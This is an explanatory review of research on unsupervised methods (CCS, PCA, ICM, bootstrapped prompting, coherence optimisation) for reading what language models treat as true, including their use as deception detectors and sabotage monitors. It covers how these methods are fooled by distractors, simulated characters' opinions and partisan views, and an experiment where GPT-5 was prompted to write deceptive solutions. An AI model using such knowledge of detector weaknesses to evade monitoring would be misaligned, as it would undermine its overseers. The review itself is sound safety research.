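Burns expected only a few features in a language model to behave like truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can do so, as measured by the CCS loss. The researchers explain in *Discussion*, an essay accompanying the paper, that they had wanted to use CCS to build a deception detector. They ended up more than 95 percent confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help make AI systems safe.

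### The two theorems

Let h be any function that gives each question q the value 1 or 0. It could be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Now define a probe by its readings on the yes text and the no text:

p(x⁺) = h(q)

p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

If the feature holds, the probe reads 1 on the yes text and 0 on the no text. If it doesn't, the readings are the other way round. Either way they add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The answer that CCS takes from the probe is:

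p̃ = ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q)

This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even. This completes the proof of the first theorem.

The second theorem shows that truth has no advantage in loss over other features, even for trained probes, whose loss isn't exactly zero. For any probe and any target feature g, there is another probe that has the same loss and answers every question according to g. This new probe keeps the original readings where the answer already matches g and replaces each reading r with 1 − r where it doesn't. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair adds up to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so both differ from 1 by the same amount.

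This combines the probe with another feature by exclusive or (⊕), which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. If f is the probe's original answer, f ⊕ g is 1 on exactly the questions where the readings need to flip.

The second theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term is small only when a reading is near 0, so it gives 0.2² = 0.04 for the first pair of readings above and 0.1² = 0.01 for the second. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to favor low readings, so they squared the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) instead, which gives 0.01 for both pairs. They also used this version in their experiments.

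### What changes when the probe is linear

Both theorems allow the probe to be any function of the text, even a lookup table with a separate entry for each text. CCS uses a linear probe, which is far more limited. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express the solutions in their proofs, and that training may not find them.

The restriction may not exclude much on the training questions. It does exclude answering "yes" to everything, because CCS subtracts the group means, so the differences between yes and no texts average to zero and can't all point the same way. But LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, while 1,000 contrast pairs contain only 2,000 texts. With more dimensions than texts, a linear probe can usually fit any mixture of yes and no answers.

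Answers fitted in this way won't carry over to new questions unless the model encodes the exclusive or of h and "this text gives the answer no". Encoding h alone isn't enough. The number of letters in a question is the same whichever answer follows it, so a probe that read h directly would give both texts in a pair the same value and fail the negation test. Whether models encode such combinations is an empirical question.

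### Random words at the end of a prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla (a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters), T5, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They used CCS, principal component analysis (PCA), and k-means, which sorts the pairs into two clusters. In each experiment they compared an ordinary prompt with a modified one, and trained 50 probes per method from different random starting points.

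The first experiment used film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two answers. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well from the ordinary prompts, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to 50 percent, chance level. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy.

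When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still mostly found the correct answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The effect was weaker in the instruction-trained T5, although some of its CCS probes also learned the word.

It is puzzling that a consistent probe could learn the word at all, since both texts in a pair end with the same one. Samuel Marks, who studies how models represent truth, raised this in the comments on *Discussion*. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe had learned an exclusive or:

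| End of text | Word is "banana" | Answer is "negative" | Exclusive or |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative, banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| positive, shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative, shed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 1 within each pair, as negation consistency requires. The combined answer is 1 for every "banana" review and 0 for every "shed" review. Subtracting the group means doesn't remove the distractor, because the last column averages ½ for the positive texts and ½ for the negative ones. Truth has the same structure, because a text is true when exactly one of "the review is positive" and "the answer is 'negative'" holds. Shah therefore thought it unclear how more normalisation could remove the distractor without also removing truth.

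### Do models really encode exclusive-or features?

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports that Shah was right, although Marks had doubted that a model would encode such useless combinations and had set out to prove him wrong. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" was true. This still worked after he subtracted the means of the negated and unnegated statements separately, which made "contains 'not'" itself unreadable.

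Other evidence was weaker. A commenter who tried a similar combination on a different model got over 90 percent accuracy on each feature separately but at most 75 percent on their exclusive or. A probe can score 75 percent just by detecting whether at least one of the features is present, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases.

Even if models encode many such combinations, they can't encode all of them. Another commenter gave a proof that a model needs roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to read the exclusive or of every subset of n features. With 5,120 dimensions, n can be at most 24, and a language model surely tracks more features than that. The first theorem's claim about arbitrary features therefore doesn't extend to linear probes on new questions, because a linear probe can find only features that the model encodes linearly.

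One could still defend CCS by appealing to salience. In Marks's data, "contains 'not'" appeared along the first principal component and "starts with Alice" along the third, but their exclusive or became visible only from the sixth onwards. If useless combinations of features usually have low salience, a search for prominent differences may miss them. A co-author of the DeepMind paper agreed that their salience is probably low, but saw "true according to Alice" as a different kind of feature because it is useful for a model to track.

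More recent tests suggest that truth is not reliably the most salient feature, even in fairly natural data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even though the prompt asked for something else. On sequences of computer commands, where the task was to tell safe from malicious ones, features such as answer length interfered. Adding labelled easy questions to the CCS loss and combining many probes each helped sometimes, but not reliably.

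### When the distractor is somebody's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues next tested opinions, which are more likely than "banana" to be confused with truth. They told the model that a character called Alice is an expert on film reviews, that everyone agrees with her, and that she thinks a given review is positive or negative. They chose her view at random. When applied to Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's view accurately but not the sentiment of the review. One mention of her view was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the original T5, but the instruction-trained T5 needed several repetitions before the effect was clear.

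The researchers point out that the probe may only detect whether two words in the prompt match, which is a simpler explanation than that it finds Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the answer. A variable for whether these words match would give the same results even if the model didn't represent Alice's beliefs at all.

Their third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never states a view on the question the probe has to answer. The model had to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gives the wrong answer whenever the correct one is "company". Half of the test questions were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer on these questions, while performing relatively well on other topics. The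 probes differed only in their random starting points, so training with the same loss on the same data produced some probes that gave the correct answers about companies and others that gave Alice's. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers on these questions.

This result has not held up on smaller models. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and two others, and found that CCS probes were generally accurate and that none learned Alice's answers. The models' own choices did follow Alice in the same setting. Mistral-7B's accuracy on company questions fell from 96 to 39 percent, and Llama-3-8B's from 97 to 17. This supports CCS, since the probes recovered the correct topic while the output imitated a character who avoids it. Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference, because Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters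 as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's view more clearly. If so, the problem would get worse as models improve, but nobody in this exchange tested one model family at several sizes.

### Changes in the wording of the prompt

In a more ordinary test, Farquhar and colleagues left out the distractors and changed only the instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The plain prompt asked the model whether a proposed answer was true. A second prompt added instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. A third presented what followed as the responses of a fictional Professor Smith, who had been given the same instructions. On Chinchilla, accuracy was worst with the plain prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

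Here the researchers can't say what the probes found instead of truth. Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their results on it varied too much to interpret. They got a clearer result with Mistral-7B on another set of claims. CCS scored 66 percent with the plain prompt, 73 percent with the literal instructions and 76 percent with the professor. PCA scored 66, 79 and 79 percent on the same prompts. A probe trained with labels scored 81 percent on all three, so the information about truth was equally available each time, but the wording seems to have changed how prominent it was.

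### How far CCS and PCA agree

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods with accuracies a and b make errors independently, they agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of questions, which is 68 percent when both are 80 percent accurate. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have with independent errors. The researchers took this as a sign that the consistency condition contributes little, since they regarded PCA as ignoring consistency.

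The evidence is weaker than that, because two methods that both track truth would tend to fail on the same hard questions, and so their agreement would also exceed the baseline. PCA on contrast pairs also doesn't fully ignore consistency, since it includes a version of the same constraint, as explained earlier. The agreement shows that the two methods often find the same feature, but it doesn't explain why.

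### Removing distractors by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair called cluster normalisation, which first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. Anything that flips between the texts, such as truth or the answer word, should cancel out, while anything they share, such as "banana", remains. The method then clusters these averages and subtracts the means of the yes and no texts within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.

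The table of exclusive ors above shows why this can work. Among the "banana" reviews, the last column is 1 for every positive text and 0 for every negative one. Within this group, the column only distinguishes the two answers, so subtracting the means removes it. The difference between true and false remains as long as each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

The results on Mistral-7B, in percent correct on the film reviews, were as follows:

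| Distractor | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated view | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated view | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The method usually helped on the other five models too, but on Phi-2, CCS did worse with it when the prompt stated Alice's view. The gains also don't always mean that the method removed a belief. On Mistral-7B, most of the original CCS probes were at chance on the sentiment of the reviews, but only a few had followed Alice's view.

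Cluster normalisation barely changed the effect of prompt wording. The CCS scores for the three prompts became 65, 74 and 76 percent, and the PCA scores didn't change. Laurito and colleagues say that the normalisation doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge the model attributes to a simulated character.

Suppose, for example, that clustering puts all the company questions together. Within that cluster, the anti-capitalist Alice's answer is always the opposite of the correct one, so it flips between the two texts just as truth does. Her view therefore cancels out of the averages, as truth does, and subtracting the means removes neither.

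### What entailments would exclude

Another response is to add more constraints. Farquhar and colleagues expected this to get rid of trivial distractors like "banana", but not features that represent what somebody believes.

Two claims about a bridge, "the beam is cracked" and "the deck is corroded", can be true or false in four combinations. Each claim built from these two is defined by the combinations that make it true, so there are 2⁴ = 16 distinct claims, or eight pairs of a claim and its negation. A yes-or-no feature passes the negation test if it accepts exactly one claim from each pair, so 2⁸ = 256 different features pass. Some of these accept "the beam is cracked and the deck is corroded" but reject "the beam is cracked".

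Entailment consistency forbids that combination. If we require it whenever one claim entails another, only 12 of the 256 features remain. Four of them are the complete views of four consistent speakers, one for each state of the bridge. The other eight are majority votes among these speakers. In four of these, only three speakers vote, and in the other four, all four speakers vote and one speaker's vote counts twice. Excluding these eight requires constraints across three claims, as with the majority in the earlier bridge example.

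The four speakers remain, and no further rule of logic can exclude them. Suppose a character has a complete view of the world, w, and let h(A) be 1 if A is true in w and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of A and "not A" is true in w. If A entails B and A is true in w, then B is true in w. h also obeys every other logical rule, because such rules hold in all possible worlds. If w is the actual world, h is truth. A probe built from h as in the first theorem therefore has zero loss even with a penalty for every logical error, whether w is the actual world or a fantasy.

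Checking entailments can still rule out characters who answer inconsistently. The anti-capitalist Alice contradicts herself if she says that an audio company is an animal but correctly answers that it isn't a living thing. The confidence term also penalizes features that track average opinion. Readings of 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation are consistent but have a confidence loss of 0.3² = 0.09. A model that has good reason to be 70 percent sure gets the same penalty, though.

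The number of consistent characters a model represents now matters a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help to predict text on the internet. They have little direct evidence for this. In *Discussion* they describe trying to find such beliefs with CCS, using claims that people with a certain political stance tend to get wrong, but the resulting probes were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the team nevertheless remained 90 to 95 percent confident in their hypothesis, and one member gave it 75 percent. Varma (2024), in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, suggested going beyond consistency and looking for differences in how models represent truth and other features.

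Stricter consistency constraints may also exclude the wrong variable. *Discussion* raises doubts about whether even a very capable AI system would have coherent beliefs, since computing the probabilities that a large set of beliefs implies can be impractical. A model's own beliefs about a complicated world may then contain contradictions that a simple character's beliefs don't, and a stricter test would favour the character's beliefs.

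## Labels chosen to be consistent and mutually predictable

Logic alone can't rule out the answers of a consistent speaker, so a method that uses it to look for truth needs another way to choose among consistent sets of answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's own predictions to choose. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels each claim in a dataset as true or false, searching for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers then train the model on those labels. They start from pretrained models that haven't yet been trained as assistants.

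### The score and the search

Let D be a set of claims x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, …. Its score is:

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels)

To compute P(D), Wen and colleagues prompt the model with all the claims but one, along with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the remaining claim's label. They repeat this for every claim and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum, which they call mutual predictability, is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes, such as "true if the arithmetic is right".

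The pattern can be trivial. If every label is "true", the next "true" is easy to predict. The second term, I(D), therefore counts contradictions between pairs of labels, using simple rules. Two different answers to the same mathematical problem can't both be right, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

This penalty is weaker than it looks. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and their formula counts each contradiction twice, once for each order of the pair, so a contradiction costs 2 points. Raising the probability of a single label from 50 to 52.1 percent gains slightly more than that, since 50 × ln(0.521/0.5) = 2.06. It is no surprise, then, that the researchers still found many contradictions when they only maximized the score. They added a step that repairs contradictions directly, and the search runs as follows:

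1. Give a few claims, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that a rule connects to a labelled one. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways to label the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

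The last step comes from simulated annealing, an optimization technique that allows some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck. The search can also return to a claim and change its label.

### Four claims, step by step

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about harm:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on the tests that check a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
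4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

The probabilities in this example are invented because the paper gives none. Suppose the search starts by labelling claim 1 "true" at random, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.3. The score is 50 × ln 0.3 = −60.2. The search then picks claim 2, which the model labels "true". The two labels contradict each other, so the search compares two repairs. If claim 1 is labelled true and claim 2 false, suppose the model predicts each label from the other with probability 0.6, for a score of −51.1. If claim 1 is labelled false and claim 2 true, suppose the probability is 0.8, for a score of −22.3. The search keeps the second repair because its score is higher, and this corrects the initial random label.

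Next, the search labels claim 4 "true". If the model can now predict each of the three labels with probability 0.9, the score rises to −15.8. The search then labels claim 3 "false". If the model still predicts each label with probability 0.9, the score for four labels is −21.1, which is lower because every label adds a negative term. The temperature is now about 4.8, so the search accepts the label with probability exp(−5.3/4.8), or about one in three. If it rejects the label, it can try claim 3 again later.

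Since exactly one claim in each pair can be true, only four of the 16 possible labellings are consistent:

| Claims 1 to 4 | Pattern | Probability per label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | more harmless | 0.9 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | more harmful | 0.8 | −44.6 |
| false, true, true, false | mixed | 0.6 | −102.2 |
| true, false, false, true | mixed | 0.6 | −102.2 |

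The second labelling has every answer backwards, but it follows a clear pattern and contains no contradictions. It is rejected only because the model assigns its labels a lower probability. The consistency rules reduce 16 labellings to four, and the choice among those four depends on what the model learned from its training text.

### Results against human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. They used the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and the one with 70 billion for the other two tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on labels from different sources, along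 with the accuracy of CCS. A dash means the published tables have no figure.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM scored within about a point of training on correct labels in every case where the table allows the comparison. The researchers write that they first thought the results were too good to be true, and one of them independently replicated the findings with different code and a different model.

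The tasks differ in what they show about truth, though. On Alpaca, the "correct" answer is the majority vote of four people, while each human training label comes from one person. ICM's 2.5-point advantage means it predicted the majority's opinion better than training on individual opinions did. A variable for what most people would prefer, without any one annotator's quirks, would also produce this advantage.

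The last row of the table is more informative because the correct answers don't depend on anybody's judgement. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to identify the man's. The bloggers' own profiles supplied the correct answers. Five human annotators got 60 percent right on the test examples, while ICM got about 80 percent. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so checking for consistency could not have exposed their errors. ICM evidently drew on regularities in the model that the annotators didn't notice. It is less clear how ICM would have performed if the model had also learned a strong but false stereotype about how men and women write.

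To find the method's limits, the researchers invented a preference the model could not guess. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can elicit only concepts already salient to the model. A preference for the sun is perfectly consistent and easy to apply once a few examples reveal it, but the search never receives those examples, so it finds some other pattern.

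The researchers also tried the method on a larger scale with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train a reward model, a model that scores another model's responses during training. The resulting assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels on average, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another model from the same company did the scoring, so the result is evidence about the assistant's quality but provides little evidence about truth.

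### Which ingredients matter

Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the main reason for their success. Removing the consistency rules made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, although on Alpaca the search then nearly always gave every claim the same label. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, published in January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined the method's components and reached a different conclusion.

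They measured how much of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with correctly labelled examples each simpler method closes. If a model scores 60 percent with no examples and 80 percent with correctly labelled ones, a method that reaches 75 percent closes three quarters of the gap. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of it, depending on the task. Such examples can't teach the model which claims are true, but they do show it the kind of question and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label did almost as well as many correct ones. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61 percent with random labels and about 68 percent with correct ones.

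To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping. The model labels some claims without examples, those labels go into the prompt as examples for the next batch, and the process repeats once or twice. Between rounds, the researchers made the labels consistent. For a mathematical problem with several proposed solutions, they marked as true the solution that the model rated most likely to be true, along with every solution that had the same final answer, and marked the others false. The combination recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap with prompting, and 91 to 99 percent of the corresponding gap when they trained the model on the labels. For training on Alpaca and GSM8K, making the model's first guesses consistent was almost enough without bootstrapping.

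So the explicit search for mutually predictable labels seems unnecessary on these tasks. Mutual predictability may still matter, because bootstrapping also chooses each label based on earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predictable from one another. Consistency helps when the model's most confident judgements are used to decide the less confident ones. This improves accuracy if the model is usually right when it is most confident. But if its most confident answer is a popular misconception, consistency leads it to label the correct answer false.

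The follow-up also casts doubt on the TruthfulQA result. The rule was supposed to be that two different answers can't both be true, but the code used the answer key to group answers, forcing those that were all correct or all incorrect to receive the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't its country's seat of government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the code required the model to label them all true or all false. A model that has learned only that London is a capital can then get all four right. The 90.9 percent in the table therefore reflects some information from the answer key, and the large lead over CCS on this task isn't a fair comparison.

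Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. With the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked near 65 percent and fell to about 60 percent. A researcher with no correct labels would not know when to stop the search. The search is also slow. Each step recomputes the prediction for every existing label, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of claims.

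All these results come from small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model new things, which the model's own labels can't do. They didn't test ICM at this size.

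### Stress tests with a rival to truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) identify three properties of ordinary benchmarks that make truth easier to find and that real applications might lack: no other feature is more salient than truth, the examples are evenly balanced between true and false, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these properties to test CCS, PCA and other probes. Because ICM took so much compute, they tested bootstrapped prompting instead.

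For the first test, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In the second, one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. In the third, one solution was written in the past or future tense. None of these changes was related to which solution was correct. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation, and within 2 with the altered tense. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the opinion had the largest effect because it is more salient to the model than style. Earlier experiments had shown that a character's opinion could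 mislead probes, and this test found the same weakness in prompting methods. Normalizing the activations within clusters, the fix proposed for those earlier cases, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA here.

The second dataset was the set of political claims mentioned earlier, from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each claim is labeled as factually correct or incorrect and as leaning politically left or right, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When prompted for political leaning, all the methods mostly identified it. When prompted for factual correctness, every method except combinations of PCA probes still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Similarly, when prompted for whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the labels for toxicity at least as closely as those for sexual explicitness.

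These results weaken the argument from consistency more than the professor example does, because nobody planted the rival feature in the prompt and the researchers explicitly asked for factual correctness. A classifier that marks left-wing statements true and right-wing ones false breaks none of the rules that these methods check. It labels statements as a partisan would, and a partisan's view is one of the coherent rivals to truth that we would most like to exclude.

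### Imbalanced examples and questions without answers

A developer who wants to detect sabotage may have thousands of examples of normal behaviour and hardly any of sabotage. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some safe and some designed to download and run malicious software. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training data and used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

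Scores were already low with balanced data, and when 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained instead with correct labels on a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

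In a similar test on GSM8K, CCS and PCA became significantly worse when the training set contained only correct solutions. This was expected because, as explained earlier, subtracting the group means should remove the difference between true and false when all the examples have the same correct answer. But with only incorrect solutions, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data, which the researchers call surprising and don't explain.

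The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the political claims intermediate scores. To check this, Canavan and colleagues computed what share of the total spread in scores came from the spread within the mathematical claims:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

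G stands for the scores on GSM8K, P for the scores on the political claims, and μ for the average of each. The result is 100 percent if the mathematical claims score 1 or −1 in equal numbers and every political claim scores 0, and 50 percent if the political claims are also split equally between 1 and −1. All the unsupervised methods had results below 60 percent, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematical claims.

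Some probes had only learned to tell mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting failed differently and began marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The model's first guesses presumably leaned that way, and each round used the previous round's guesses as examples. The labels became more uniform and easier to predict from one another, until they matched the opinions of one consistent speaker.

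### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, which were either random directions or the top principal components, because truth may be among the next few most salient features if it isn't the most salient one. In one version they combined the probes by voting, reversing each new probe's answers unless it agreed with the group on more than half of the examples. The second remedy was to add labelled data from an easy task, where people can be sure of the answers. They either added the error on this task to the CCS loss or gave more weight to the probes that did well on it.

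Combining PCA probes by vote avoided the political rival in the PolitiFact data but not the toxicity rival in the news comments. Easy labels helped with the computer commands, but only on the larger model. Neither remedy was reliable overall. The vote's unreliability isn't surprising, because most of the probes can follow the same wrong feature, just as most people can share a misconception. Easy labels have more promise in principle, because they exclude any rival that gets the easy questions wrong. But a partisan also knows which of two numbers is larger, so labels on that task can't distinguish a partisan's view from the truth about politics.

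### Coherence as a short description

If consistency excludes so little, it needs explaining why these methods do so well on ordinary benchmarks. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose that they work by pulling the answers towards what the pretrained model already expects. They define the coherence χ of a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃, … as:

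χ = log₂P(a₁) + log₂P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

P is the pretrained model's probability for an answer, given the answers before it. For an ideal reasoner, the order of the answers doesn't matter, and χ is the logarithm of the probability that all the answers occur together. Language models only approximate this. −χ is also the length in bits of the shortest encoding of the answers under a code based on the model's probabilities, so the model could compress highly coherent answers well.

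In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent choose mustard or something else for burgers and, independently, ketchup or something else for fries, so the four combinations are equally common. On each question, mayonnaise is the least popular choice, at 30 percent against 35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3 (χ = −1.74), while mustard with ketchup has 0.175 (χ = −2.51), so the most coherent pair of answers comes from the group with the most uniform tastes.

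Qiu and colleagues connect coherence to accuracy through a standard idea from learning theory, regularization, which adds a penalty for complicated solutions so that a system doesn't merely memorize its examples. Suppose N questions have known answers. The rule is to choose the set of answers that maximizes:

accuracy on the N known questions − √[(−2χ + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Qiu and colleagues prove that the accuracy on all questions is at least 1 − √[(2G + 2log₂(1/δ)) / N], where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, N is the number of known answers, and G is twice the length of the true answers in bits, plus 1.44. If the true answers take 100 bits and δ is 5 percent, 10,000 known answers guarantee an accuracy of about 80 percent, and 1,000 guarantee only 36 percent. The guarantee is stronger when the true answers take fewer bits, so the best expectations to start from are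 those closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They take a pretrained model to be the closest approximation available.

They acknowledge that maximizing a lower bound on accuracy isn't the same as achieving the highest accuracy, and that they haven't compared their approach with other kinds of regularization. The theorem also assumes that some answers are known, and its formula has no meaning for N = 0, the case ICM was made for. For that case, they conjecture that maximizing coherence alone can work because the pretrained model has already absorbed many correct answers from its training data.

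One of their experiments supports the idea that coherence can detect falsehood. GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematical problems, and a tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters judged them. The judge assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored them one at a time. But when it scored solutions to about five related problems together, the honest ones made each other more predictable than the deceptive ones did. However, GPT-5 was prompted to deceive, and each deceptive solution only had to look convincing by itself. Deceptive solutions that all follow the same false theory would be a harder test.

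### When the model's expectations come from human text

The theory requires a model's expectations to be close to the process that generates correct answers, but pretraining brings them close to the process that generates human text. The two processes differ wherever people share a misconception. A correct answer takes 0.15 bits to encode if the model gives it a probability of 90 percent, but 3.3 bits if the model gives it 10 percent. Thirty independent misconceptions of the second kind are enough to use up the 100 bits in the example above.

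Qiu and colleagues reply to the worry that coherence might favor a conspiracy theory. They argue that the full set of true answers only has to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model, even if the truth isn't the most probable answer to every question. An example shows that this condition isn't enough. Suppose careful authors wrote 95 percent of the text a model learned from, and on any yes-or-no question they are right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Followers of a false doctrine wrote the other 5 percent, and they give the wrong answer 99 percent of the time. Asked a single question, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 86 percent.

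For n questions, the probability of getting all of them right is about 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ, and the probability of giving the doctrine's answer to all of them is about 0.05 × 0.99ⁿ. The first is 19 times the second when n is 0, but each question multiplies the second by 1.1 relative to the first. With 31 or more questions, the most coherent set of answers is wrong on every question. Qiu and colleagues' proposed condition still holds at 31 questions, since the true answers are far more coherent than an average set (about 5 bits compared with about 14). But the doctrine's answers are more coherent still, because its followers rarely deviate from it.

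ICM's score is even more vulnerable. It measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, so it doesn't account for how rare the doctrine is to begin with. With only four questions, three wrong answers are enough to identify the doctrine, and the model then predicts the fourth wrong answer with a probability of 97 percent. Three correct answers predict the fourth with a probability of only 90 percent, so the all-wrong labelling scores higher. An actual search might not find that labelling, since the search chooses labels by the model's predictions and most of those start out correct. In that case, the search gets the right answers because of where it started and because it failed to find the highest-scoring labels.

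Real errors are not so neatly divided between two groups, but there is some evidence for both parts of the example. In the experiments on small models described earlier, the correct answer had a slight advantage over a false rule that added a fixed error to the product of two numbers, with 55.6 percent of the probability. Krestnikov also tried longer false rules, which took the error from a table of 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The correct answer's share fell to 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent respectively. The longer false rules did no worse than the short one, which counts against the hope that training will favour truth because truth is simpler.

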